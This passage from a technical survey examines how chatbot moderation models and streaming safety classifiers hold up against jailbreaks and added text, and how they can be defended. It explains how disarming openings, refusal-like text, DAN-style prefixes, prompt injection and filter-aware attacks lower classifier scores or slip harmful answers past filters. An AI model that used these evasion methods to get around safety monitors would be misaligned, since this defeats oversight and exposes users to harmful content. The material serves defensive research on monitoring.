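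She and colleagues checked 150 of the changed verdicts on answers by hand and found that 64 percent had gone from right to wrong. The rest were corrections, so the overall loss of accuracy was smaller than the number of changes suggests. A single passage caused most of the changes, and adding more made little difference. For four of the five models, random passages changed slightly fewer verdicts on answers than relevant ones did. The passages were harmless and not written to mislead a judge. They were in the question, so the experiment shows that text outside an answer can change the verdict on it. This matters for any moderation model that reads the whole conversation.

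### Jailbreaks against a filter on each side

A moderation model that performs poorly on its own may still stop most attacks when paired with a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this combination in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They applied ten published jailbreak methods to 417 harmful prompts and sent the resulting prompts to seven chatbots, including GPT-4o. Six filters screened the prompts, and five of them also screened the answers. The filters included Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation service and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that they used as a judge.

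At least one filter detected nearly every technique. Methods that left the harmful request in plain view were particularly easy to catch. When o3 checked both the prompt and the answer, at most 9 percent of attempts passed both checks for any combination of method and chatbot. The researchers conclude that earlier studies, which tested jailbreaks on chatbots without filters, may have exaggerated how well they would work in practice.

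The researchers' second main finding is about the drawbacks of this protection. They also gave the filters ordinary harmful prompts and harmless prompts on similar subjects.

| Filter | Harmful prompts detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

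Xin and colleagues name PromptGuard and o3 as the filters that caught even the better-disguised attacks. PromptGuard had some of the highest detection rates against jailbreaks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt, so those rates do not show that it can distinguish the two. The o3 filter wrongly flagged about one harmless prompt in seven, and each item took about seven seconds and cost about a cent. Llama Guard was much faster and made fewer false positives, but up to 48 percent of jailbreak attempts passed both of its checks, depending on the method and the chatbot.

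The harmless prompts were deliberately similar to the harmful ones. For example, the counterpart to a request for bomb-making instructions asked for a tutorial on how bomb technology had developed over recent decades. The filters would flag a smaller share of everyday conversations, so these false positive rates are best used to compare the filters with one another.

The share of attempts that pass both checks also differs from the share that succeed, because it includes refusals, which an output filter has no reason to flag. Xin and colleagues observed higher pass rates with two Llama chatbots that were hard to jailbreak, and suggested that the attacks that work on such models are stealthier. Refusals could explain at least some of the difference.

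The output checks can be judged more fairly where the chatbot nearly always complied. When one jailbreak method was used on a Mistral chatbot, GPT-4 graded 98 percent of the answers as harmful. Llama Guard detected 87 percent of the prompts but only 69 percent of the answers, and OpenAI's service detected 71 percent and 34 percent. GPT-4 may have made some mistakes, but probably not enough to explain differences this large.

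Most of these jailbreaks targeted the chatbot and were not designed to get past a filter. In a smaller experiment, the researchers adapted the same method to take account of OpenAI's moderation verdict on the answer. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4 to 88.3 percent, compared with 97.6 percent without the filter. The adapted version needed an average of 3.42 rounds instead of 2.03, which is still very few. The 88.3 percent rate is a better guide to how the filter would perform against a determined user than the results for attacks that ignored it, although Xin and colleagues rightly stress that the filter made the attack take more work.

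Published work since 2024 reports success against some guarded systems.

### From one error to the risk of the whole system

For added text to get a harmful answer to the user, the chatbot has to comply with the request, reproduce the text closely enough for it to work, and have the moderation model make a mistake. Suppose the chances of these are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. These numbers are invented. If they are independent, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

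0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06

or 6 percent. The chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.06)^20 ≈ 0.71

or about 71 percent. A moderation model that is wrong 40 percent of the time therefore gives a fairly low risk for one attempt and a high risk for a persistent user.

| Chatbot complies | Text reproduced | Moderation model errs | One attempt | Twenty attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
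| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 96% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.6% | 11% |

In the third row, the moderation model has a false negative rate of 1.00, as WildGuard did against the harmless text, but the chatbot refuses 99 percent of the time. In the fourth, the chatbot complies much more often, but the moderation model misses only 4 percent of the harmful answers. The two systems are about equally risky. A false negative rate of 1.00 is a serious defect in a moderation model, but how often harmful answers reach the user also depends on how often the chatbot refuses.

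None of the studies above measured the middle figure, the chance that a chatbot reproduces the added text well enough. It probably varies a great deal with the kind of text, because chatbots routinely write ordinary paragraphs on request but would have to copy a meaningless string exactly.

The calculation also assumes that a request the chatbot will answer is no more likely than any other to get past the moderation model. This is doubtful because both are language models trained on similar examples, and mild wording can get a request past both. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests this with 647 harmful requests, each in three versions from mild to blunt. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15 percent of the mildest versions and 94 percent of the bluntest. Among the mildest requests that the chatbot answered, Llama Guard 3 flagged 4 percent, and the best of the four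 moderation models flagged 55 percent. All four did better on requests the chatbot refused than on those it answered, whatever the wording. The models were checking requests rather than answers, but an answer to a mildly worded request may well be mild in tone too.

Suppose we change the invented example so that half of all requests are mildly worded, and for these the chatbot complies with probability 0.5 and the moderation model errs with probability 0.7. For the other half, which are blunt, both probabilities are 0.1. The averages are still 0.3 and 0.4, and the chance of reproducing the text is still 0.5. But the chance of success is 17.5 percent for a mild request and 0.5 percent for a blunt one, an average of 9 percent instead of 6. Testing the chatbot and the moderation model separately would give the right averages, but multiplying them would underestimate the system's risk by a third.

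Two checks by the same filter can also fail together. In the test with the Mistral chatbot, OpenAI's service missed 29 percent of the prompts and 66 percent of the answers. If those misses were independent, about 19 percent of attempts would have passed both checks, but Xin and colleagues report 28 percent. For Llama Guard, the expected figure was 4 percent and the actual figure 8 percent. In both cases, the second check added less protection than its own detection rate suggests.

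The link between stages can also help the defender. A prompt that asks for odd text around a harmful answer may look more suspicious than the harmful request alone, which would make the chatbot or an input filter more likely to stop it. The added text most likely to mislead the moderation model would then reach it less often than the calculation assumes.

Repeated attempts, like the stages, are not independent. If a system always gives the same response to the same prompt, sending it twenty times leaves the risk at 6 percent. But most users who fail will change something, and they can learn from what was refused. In the example with mild and blunt requests, twenty separate attempts give about a 98 percent chance of at least one success with mild wording and about a 10 percent chance with blunt wording.

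## Scoring an answer continuously as it is generated

WildGuard flagged 49 of 50 harmful answers, but none of them once Eiras and colleagues had added harmless text to the end. Running it on each answer before the added text arrived would have caught those 49. A streaming classifier does this by scoring the answer at every token, and the system stops the answer at the first score that reaches the threshold.

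Anthropic's 2025 Constitutional Classifiers system uses two language models that Sharma and colleagues trained to detect dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the streaming output classifier reads only the answer.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

Training starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about which content is permitted and which is restricted. Anthropic's announcement of the system (February 2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A constitution for chemical weapons restricts help with obtaining certain chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry. It also counts advice on counterfeiting money as harmless, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons information.

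A language model that complies with any request then writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software produces variants of the remaining text by translating it, paraphrasing it and applying known jailbreak techniques. The developers add ordinary harmless material from contractors to complete a large labelled training set that contains no users' conversations.

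Adding examples of the permitted categories made the classifiers over 40 percent more robust to jailbreaks in one comparison. Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds according to how many harmless queries the system may block, so a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without wrongly refusing more queries.

The training examples also determine how well the classifier copes with added text. If harmful answers appear in training with many different openings and endings, and are always labelled "harmful", the classifier is less likely to treat the added text as evidence of safety. Refusals labelled "harmful" are errors and need to be filtered out, but the filter might also discard harmful answers that merely open like refusals. WildGuard failed on harmful answers with refusal-like text attached, so a classifier would benefit from training on such examples.

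The input classifier also receives written instructions to watch for harmful requests inside fiction or long stretches of harmless text. The output classifier has no such instructions and relies on its training.

### The training loss

The output classifier is a language model with a value head, an added component that turns the model's internal state at each token into a score between 0 and 1. Sharma and colleagues found that a classifier trained to predict its verdict as a word did somewhat better, but they chose the value head because it made streaming simpler.

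Each score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given the tokens so far. Let h be 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, let T be the number of tokens in the answer, and let p_k be the score after the first k tokens. In this notation, training adjusts the model to reduce

loss = λN + B(h, p_1) + B(h, p_2) + … + B(h, p_T)

where

B(h, p) = −h ln p − (1 − h) ln(1 − p)

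B is the binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply when the model is confident and wrong. For a harmful answer, the penalty is 0.11 at a score of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1. For a harmless answer, the order is reversed. The sum applies the penalty at every token, so training favours recognising a harmful answer as early as possible.

N is the usual loss for training a language model, and it measures how badly the model predicts each next token. λ is the weight given to N. Sharma and colleagues include N as regularization, to restrain what the model learns. It probably helps the model keep its general knowledge of language while it learns to classify.

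The developers label every token in a harmful answer "harmful", including those in a harmless introduction, so they don't have to mark where the harm begins, which is difficult. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which introduces a test set for streaming classifiers, points out that harm often depends on how words combine, so a single token may have no stable label.

The drawback is that the classifier must predict from the introduction whether the answer will turn out harmful. If half the training answers with a certain opening turn out harmful, the score that minimises the loss during that opening is 0.5, even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. Cunningham and colleagues noted this when they designed a different loss for a later system. If only one in a hundred such answers turns out harmful, the best score is 0.01. That is a sensible forecast until the harmful passage arrives, when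 the classifier must give the new evidence much more weight than the opening.

### Keeping the highest score

Suppose a classifier produces the following scores for an answer in five parts, and the threshold is 0.80. The cumulative maximum is the highest score so far.

| Part | Score | Cumulative maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Stop |
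| 4 | 0.40 | 0.85 | Never sent |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Never sent |

A check that used only the last score, 0.10, would pass the whole answer. The cumulative maximum stops the answer at the third part, so in a live system the chatbot would not write the last two parts.

Text that comes later cannot undo the stop. The classifier reads from left to right, so each score depends only on the text up to that point. If g now stands for the highest score in an answer, then

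g(a + y + b) ≥ g(a + y), for every b

This is half of the monotone property. It holds whether b is a disclaimer, a request for a safe verdict, an adversarial suffix or 10,000 words of unrelated text, even if the classifier saw nothing like b in training.

Sharma and colleagues also use the cumulative maximum in training. Suppose the five scores in the table belong to a harmful answer. Penalising each score separately gives a total penalty of 7.29, of which 3.22 comes from the low scores in the last two parts. With the cumulative maximum, those two parts are each treated as scoring 0.85, and the total penalty falls to 4.40. The classifier therefore doesn't have to keep its score high once it has found the harm.

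If the answer is harmless, the same change raises the total from 2.84 to 6.02, because the mistaken score of 0.85 now counts three times. The higher total reflects actual use, where one wrong high score prevents the user from seeing the rest of the answer.

Training on the maximum from the start can be unstable, since at each position the model learns only from the highest-scoring token so far. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two methods. At token k, the score that enters the loss is

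(1 − ω)p_k + ωM_k

where M_k is the cumulative maximum. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

### Stopping before the explanation arrives

A stop is final even if the later text would have made the answer harmless. In the bleach-and-ammonia example, the user never sees the warning if the opening myth scores above the threshold.

*FreoStream* (2026), which proposes another streaming moderation model, attributes two common failures to this missing context: blocking sensitive but harmless content, and detecting jailbreaks less reliably. Jailbreaks are harder to detect because an answer may look harmless until late in the text. A streaming classifier can still catch it then, but the user has already read the earlier part.

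Some classifiers also stop answers before anything harmful appears. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 answers where the harmful part was easy to locate. Two streaming models, Qwen3Guard's streaming version and SCM-7B, tended to intervene before that token. The paper suggests they were reacting to keywords. Stopping early can be useful if the answer was about to become harmful, and Anthropic's loss rewards such correct forecasts. But a classifier that reacts to a keyword will also stop harmless answers that contain it.

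Developers can require more than one high score. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a rule that stops an answer only after the classifier has labelled k tokens harmful. With k set to 2 and a threshold of 0.80, the example answer would get through, because only one of its scores is high enough.

Averaging neighbouring scores has a similar effect. One of the probes that Kramár and colleagues tested keeps a running average of the scores. Each new average is half the latest score plus half the previous average, and the probe uses the highest average it reaches. For the five scores above, that is only 0.49, so the answer gets through. This is an error only if the 0.85 was a real detection.

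Both rules still protect against text that comes later, because neither a count of harmful tokens nor the highest running average can fall as the answer continues. But they are less sensitive to short harmful passages.

### Text that comes first

The cumulative maximum offers no such protection against text added at the start of an answer. The classifier reads this text before the harmful passage, so it can affect every score that follows. The scores below are invented, like those above.

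| Part of the harmful answer | Score without an opening | Score after an added opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Highest | 0.85 | 0.45 |

With a threshold of 0.80, the answer now passes because all the scores are low, including the maximum. A DAN-style prefix or a paragraph that sounds like a refusal would be in this position if the chatbot wrote it at the top of its answer.

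Eiras and colleagues tested judges on complete answers. ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 missed over three times as many harmful answers when harmless text came both before and after them as when it came only after. The HarmBench judge missed fewer when the text was on both sides, so adding text before a harmful answer doesn't always help it evade detection.

A streaming classifier gets more chances to catch harmful text than a judge that gives one verdict. A harmful passage of 300 tokens produces 300 scores, and a misleading opening has to keep all of them below the threshold. The opening might lose its influence as harmful detail accumulates. How quickly this happens depends on the classifier and its training, not on the use of the maximum score.

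Besides training on varied openings, developers can lower the threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.40 would stop the answer despite the opening, but it would also stop every harmless answer that scores between 0.40 and 0.80 at any point.

### Scoring sections separately

Another option is to divide the answer into sections, score each as if it were a complete answer and keep the highest score. Text in one section then can't lower the score of another, but added text can still lower the score of a section that also contains the harmful passage.

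Scoring each section separately also removes context that the classifier may need. A section that tells the reader to pour the second liquid into the first is dangerous only if an earlier section names two liquids that are dangerous to mix. Someone could spread harmful instructions over several sections that each look harmless. The classifier may also wrongly flag a quoted threat if the explanation for quoting it is in another section.

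A boundary between sections can also split a harmful passage. Overlapping the sections reduces this problem but requires more checks, which produce more false positives.

Suppose a 1,000-token answer has twenty sections of 50 tokens, and each check has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 0.02

or about 2 percent, twenty times the rate for a single check. If each section starts halfway through the previous one, there are 39 checks and the figure is about 3.8 percent. To get back to 0.1 percent for the whole answer with twenty checks, each check could wrongly flag only about one harmless section in 20,000. The operator would have to raise the threshold to achieve that, and more harmful sections would then pass.

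In practice, false positives cluster in fewer answers than they would if they were independent, because a chemistry lesson that triggers one is more likely than a cake recipe to trigger another. For answers with twenty sections, the true share wrongly flagged is between 0.1 and 2 percent.

The same problem affects any classifier that checks an answer repeatedly, even if each check reads everything from the beginning. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several moderation models after every sentence and counted how many harmless answers each model flagged at any point. The table gives their results on StreamSafe, a test set they built, whose answers include the chatbot's reasoning.

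| Model | F1 on complete answers | Harmless answers flagged at any point |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 95.4 | 45% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91.8 | 59% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0 | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8 | 7% |

Most of WildGuard's false positives probably came from partial answers. If it had wrongly flagged 45 percent of the harmless answers when they were complete, it could hardly have reached an F1 of 95.4, unless the test set contained very few harmless answers. Running an existing model at every sentence, as in the WildGuard example at the start of this section, can therefore wrongly flag many harmless answers even if the model judges complete answers well.

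The share of harmless answers that get flagged varies a lot between test sets. On BeaverTails, another collection of chatbot answers, GPT-5.5 flagged 25 percent of the harmless answers at some point. SentGuard, the model that Yu and colleagues trained on partial answers, averaged 7.4 percent across five test sets. Training on partial answers seems to help, although Yu and colleagues made one of the five test sets themselves.

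An operator could run a streaming classifier over the whole answer and also score sections separately. The streaming classifier would take context into account, and the section scores would limit how much text added at the start could affect the result. But the combined system would flag every harmless answer that either method wrongly flagged. Section scores are easiest to justify for usable instructions, which stay dangerous whatever text surrounds them.

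### Attempts to break the prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype of its system by offering rewards to outsiders who could break it. Of the 405 people it invited, 183 took an active part, defined as sending at least 15 queries and having at least three blocked. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports of their hours, which may be too high.

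Each participant tried to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. A language model graded the answers by comparing them with those of a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's. The most successful participant got similarly detailed answers to six questions across all of their reports.

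The prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which is far too much for a general chatbot. Few techniques could get past such a strict system, so these results are weak evidence about a version with a practical threshold.

Participants tried role-play, prompt injection and DAN-style prompts, among many other techniques. The study tested complete jailbreaks and did not score the same harmful answer with and without text around it, so it could not isolate the effect of added text. Some attempts may have put misleading text into the answers, but the results don't show how often this happened or how much it lowered the scores.

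In many of the best-scoring attempts, participants asked for related information in vaguer terms, or got very long answers that happened to match items on the grader's list, without really defeating the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues consider many of these answers much less useful to an attacker than their grades suggest.

The researchers then took a random tenth of the participants' queries and ran them with different safeguards. They counted an attempt as a success if the answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

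| Safeguards | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Even the unguarded model gave a harmful answer to only 16 percent of the queries, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards. The input classifier reduced the number of successes out of 1,000 attempts from about 140 to 20, and the output classifier reduced it to 5.

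The output classifier thus stopped three-quarters of the successful attempts that remained. The comparison doesn't include the output classifier alone, so it doesn't show how many of the 140 that classifier would have caught. The three-quarters figure also doesn't apply to answers with added text, which may have been rare among those 20.

### A version with fewer refusals

Sharma and colleagues later trained smaller classifiers, using more examples of permitted content, to detect chemical weapons information. They tested these on about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, of which 86 percent succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4 percent succeeded with them.

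The output classifier did better on jailbreak attempts that used unfamiliar techniques than on those that resembled its training data. The researchers suggest that the unfamiliar techniques made the chatbot write worse answers, which looked more suspicious. A meaningless string in an answer might also look suspicious, though an ordinary paragraph probably wouldn't.

The rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals comes from a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The rise amounts to about 19 conversations and, according to Anthropic's announcement, was not statistically significant. The effect was larger for chemistry. In a sample of 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4 percent that the chatbot had not refused. They also flagged 26 percent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 1.5 percent of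 those in an easier test.

Sharma and colleagues estimated from 1,000 real exchanges that the input and output classifiers added 23.7 percent to the computation required. The input averaged 19,323 tokens and the answer 607. Both classifiers came from the same model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they should use about the same amount of computation per token. If so, the output classifier accounts for only about 0.7 of the 23.7 percentage points. However, the estimate treats each answer as a single complete text, so it leaves out any extra computation needed to score the answer as a stream.

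Anthropic also put a system of this kind online for a week in February 2025 and invited anyone to attack it. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Four of them got through all eight, all in the last two days, and one of the four used a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included disguised answers, role-play and prompt injection. Unlike real attackers, participants had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. This test didn't measure the effect of added text separately either.

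### How much the user sees before the stop

A streaming classifier can correctly flag an answer but stop it too late. To measure how often this happens, Sharma and colleagues took the answers that the output classifier had blocked and cut each one at the token where its score first passed the threshold. They then used a language model to judge whether the part before the cut was already harmful. The system had blocked 96.7 percent of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts, but in 117 of the blocked attempts, or 1.17 percent of all attempts, the user would already have received harmful information. The system therefore blocked about 95.5 percent of attempts in time.

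Holding text back briefly would reduce such leaks. In the design by Yu and colleagues, the chatbot writes each sentence into a hidden buffer, and the user sees it only after SentGuard has checked it together with the question and the earlier sentences. The chatbot writes the next sentence during the check, so the main delay comes before the first sentence appears. Because every check includes the start of the answer, text added there can still influence the result.

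The software must also act on the classifier's score immediately. The implementation error that Sharma and colleagues found in the prototype let up to 128 more tokens, about a fifth of an average Claude.ai answer, reach participants after a flag. The classifier's scores were correct, so checking them alone would not have revealed the error. While developing the later system, Cunningham and colleagues found more software bugs that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

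## Keeping the moderation model from obeying the text it judges

Moderation models that write their verdict in words are usually built from general language models. Among the judges that Eiras and colleagues tested, Llama Guard 3 comes from Meta's Llama 3.1, WildGuard from a Mistral model and ShieldGemma from Google's Gemma 2, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). All three learned to moderate through instruction tuning, or training on written instructions paired with the right response. The version of Qwen3Guard that writes its verdict started from a model that already followed instructions, and *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* treats moderation as an instruction-following task. The model receives the task, the policy, the list of categories, the conversation and the required output format in a single input.

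The model therefore learns to follow instructions in part of its input, and it can identify that part only by wording and position. Moderation training weakens this tendency because the correct output is always a label, but doesn't remove it. Two of the models Young tested sometimes answered a prompt instead of classifying it.

### A written verdict or a classification layer

A model that writes its verdict can choose any token in its vocabulary, so it can also write a refusal, an answer or a poem. A classification layer takes away that choice. It takes the model's internal state after reading the text, a list of numbers h, multiplies it by learned weights w and adds a constant c:

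score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + c))

No text can make a moderation model switch to another task if the model can only output a number between 0 and 1. For a model that writes its verdict, an operator can impose the same restriction by comparing only the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the first word.

Added text can still change h, the model's internal state. Suppose w·h + c is 3 for a harmful answer, which gives a score of 0.95. If added text lowers the sum by 4, the score falls to 0.27. A harmless paragraph, an adversarial suffix or an instruction could do this. When the layer sits on top of an instruction-following model, an instruction to call the answer safe may change h in a way that lowers the score, even though the model generates no text.

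Some developers avoid instruction-following models altogether. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, an encoder, which turns text into an internal representation and writes nothing. Its average F1 was 82.90, compared with 82.05 for GuardReasoner-1B, a model about three times its size that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents another encoder, which ranked second at judging answers among the open models compared, though it was at least 23 times smaller than the others.

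Encoders like these are not trained to follow instructions, but neither comparison included text added to mislead the model. Na found that reading 512 tokens was enough to match GuardReasoner-1B on public test sets, most of which have short texts or put the decisive content early. Chatbot answers can be much longer, and an operator would have to check every part of them.

*Safety Reconstructed* uses a different kind of score. Its model, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how probable the answer would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and picks the label that explains the answer better. The user's prompt serves only as context, which limits the influence of misleading features in it. But text added to the answer is part of what the model has to explain. For a harmful answer y followed by added text b, the rules of probability give

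ln [P(y + b | unsafe) / P(y + b | safe)] = ln [P(y | unsafe) / P(y | safe)] + ln [P(b | y, unsafe) / P(b | y, safe)]

The last term is negative if the model rates b as more typical of safe answers, and enough such text could make this term outweigh the first.

### Fixed and random delimiters

Delimiters show the moderation model where the judged text starts and ends. If they are always the same, an answer can include a copy of the closing delimiter, and the model may take whatever follows as the operator's instructions. Software can delete such copies before it adds the real delimiters. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) describes a system that does this to protect AI screening of job applications. However, a simple deletion rule misses near copies, which a language model may still read as delimiters.

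A random delimiter is a new string for each check, as Stuart_Armstrong and rgorman suggested in 2022. This works well for output moderation because the software can choose the string after the chatbot has finished its answer, so neither the user nor the chatbot can have seen it. A streaming system has to choose the string earlier and keep it out of the chatbot's input. If the string has 128 random bits, the chance of guessing it is 1 in 2^128.

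So random delimiters prevent forgery. They do nothing to stop the model obeying an instruction that sits between two genuine markers.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers took deliberately poor answers, added text intended to raise the grade, and asked language models to score the results. These models graded quality rather than harm, but like an output moderation model, they read a whole answer from an untrusted source. The table gives averages for machine translation across six language pairs. Without a defence, about 60 percent of attacks succeeded. The comparison figure for the last row was 66 percent.

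| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Change in percentage points | Normal scoring preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delimiters | 61.1% | +1.4 | 93% |
| Task repeated after the answer | 63.8% | +4.1 | 92% |
| Extra warning in the instructions | 61.8% | +2.1 | 93% |
| Separate channels, without training | 59.8% | −6.5 | 84% |

The first three defences had no measurable benefit. The small increases seen with them are about as large as the variation between language pairings, so they aren't evidence of harm either.

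An attack counted as successful if it raised the score at all, after adjusting for any change in the answer's quality. A rise from 2 to 3 out of 10 would seldom change a decision to allow or block an answer, so the share of moderation verdicts that flip could be much lower than the attack success rate. However, a determined user would take the defence into account, which none of these attacks did.

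The wording of the judge's prompt made a bigger difference. In a separate test, judges chose between the poor answer and a good one. With the same kind of added text, one Mistral model failed to prefer the good answer in 37.5 percent of comparisons under one prompt template and 96.25 percent under another. Under a template that the researchers had optimised, the failure rate was 14.17 percent. An operator who edits a moderation prompt should therefore repeat the tests for added text, even if the policy stays the same.

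Warnings have worked much better for AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in the files and program output that agents read while they worked. On a set of cases where attacks often succeeded, stronger written instructions cut the attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 percent, though some models also became worse at their tasks. With chat-safety classifiers, the attack success rate was still about 44 percent.

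One possible reason for the difference is that an injected order is usually for something unrelated to the agent's task, such as sending someone a private key. Text aimed at a judge is about the answer's merits, which the judge is supposed to consider. A moderation model also has to assess the answer, so the poor results in the table are probably the better guide.

### Tokens that only the operator can insert

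A language model reads numbered tokens rather than letters. Developers can reserve some of these numbers for markers and ensure that no typed text converts to them. If a user types the name of a marker, the software converts that name into ordinary tokens.

Answers need more care than prompts, because a chatbot produces tokens directly. If it shares a vocabulary with the moderation model, it could in principle produce a reserved token. The software can set the probability of those tokens to zero while the chatbot writes, or convert the answer to plain characters and then back to tokens with the reserved ones disabled.

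If the software is correct, text in an answer can't exactly reproduce a boundary marked with reserved tokens. A lookalike made of ordinary characters has different token IDs, but the model may still treat it as a boundary because of other text it was trained on. The model also has to be trained to understand a newly reserved token.

### Training the model to follow one channel

StruQ (Sizhe Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides that training. It puts instructions and data in separate channels and fine-tunes the model to follow instructions only from the instruction channel (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, 2026). SecAlign, a later method, trains the model to prefer responding to the authorised task over the injected one. The instruction hierarchy extends the principle to several levels of authority.

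Li, Xu and colleagues used StruQ's format and its filter for reserved markers but did not train the judges, so the last row of the table is not a fair test of StruQ. It shows only the small benefit of the format without the training.

Barach's results look much better, but they come from a simulated screener. On a set of 104 synthetic documents, some with hidden instructions, 16.7 percent of attacks still worked when filters were the only defence. Putting the applicant's text inside a marked data block stopped every attack, even without the filters. But the simulation looked for instructions only outside the block, so it could never have obeyed one inside. The result confirms that the software put the applicant's text in the right place, but it is little evidence that a real language model would ignore instructions there.

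If channel training works, it blocks instructions addressed to the moderation model, and probably role-play meant to make the model drop its rules. It does not protect against false claims, harmless text that outweighs the harmful passage, or strings that shift the learned score.

*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training can make agents reluctant to act on legitimate guidance. In one example, an agent had permission to change a password and could have looked up the verification code with its tools, but it stopped and asked the user for the code. A moderation model shouldn't have this problem, because nothing in an answer is a legitimate order to it. Developers could probably train it more strictly than an agent to ignore orders in the text it judges, although none of the work described here has tested this.

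### Harmful answers that keep their label

Training the moderation model on harmful answers with varied added text, and labelling every such answer "harmful", could help against all three ways that added text misleads a model, because this training doesn't depend on why a particular addition works.

The closest tested method is RAISED, which Dhouib and colleagues designed for agents. A frozen copy of the model first completes tasks without injected text, and the software records the copy's next-token probabilities at each step. A second copy is then trained to match those probabilities on the same tasks, whether or not the tool results contain injected instructions, so the injection should not change what it does.

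In tests on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks and attacks, this reduced the success rate of attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5 to 1.0 percent. The share of tasks the model completed rose from 64.0 to 80.5 percent under attack and fell by only one point with no attack. An improved version of SecAlign was equally robust, but it reduced the share of tasks completed with no attack by seven points.

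Keeping the original probabilities as the target also limited unwanted changes. On 500 ordinary questions, the trained model's most likely next token matched the original's 99.3 percent of the time. Two standard training methods shifted the model's probabilities at least 29 times as much on the same data.

In moderation, the equivalent would be to match the score of the answer without additions. If g₀ is the frozen model, g the model in training and B the binary cross-entropy used for streaming classifiers, the loss for one answer would be

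loss = B(g₀(y), g(y)) + B(g₀(y), g(a + y + b))

Suppose the frozen model scores the bare answer 0.9. If the new model scores the version with added text 0.3, the second penalty is 1.12. If the two scores match, the penalty falls to 0.33. However, the new model also copies the frozen model's mistakes. If the frozen model scores a harmful answer 0.2, training will keep the new model's score low, so a human label is a better target where there is one.

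Harmless answers need the same additions and should keep their "harmless" label. Otherwise the model may learn that the additions themselves indicate harm, as MD-Judge seems to have done with jailbreak templates. Developers also have to leave out additions that actually make an answer safe.

The main uncertainty is how the model handles additions unlike those in training. The Granite Guardian models handled a published template but missed many requests when Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the template. Dhouib and colleagues did not tailor their attacks to the defended model, so their 1.0 percent figure does not estimate what a user could achieve by doing so.

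### Removing or rewriting text before the check

Another approach is to remove suspicious text from the answer before the moderation model reads it. The simplest filters use fixed patterns. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Ul Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) labels each part of a prompt by its source and authority, removes markers that imitate a more trusted source, and blocks text that matches a list of forbidden instructions.

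The software intercepted all 100 attacks in the researchers' test and none of the 50 harmless requests, with a typical delay of 0.04 milliseconds. The researchers wrote the test set themselves and caution that it is small. Even with no errors on 50 harmless requests, the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 6 percent. The researchers also counted an attack as intercepted if the software removed part of it, without checking how a model would respond to the rest.

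Barach's filters also delete hidden text and invisible characters, and they convert lookalike letters from other alphabets into the Latin letters they resemble. All the attacks that escaped detection in that test used visible text, which is a drawback for a job applicant because a recruiter might notice it. A chatbot user can leave the added text in plain view, since the person reading the answer is the one who asked for that text.

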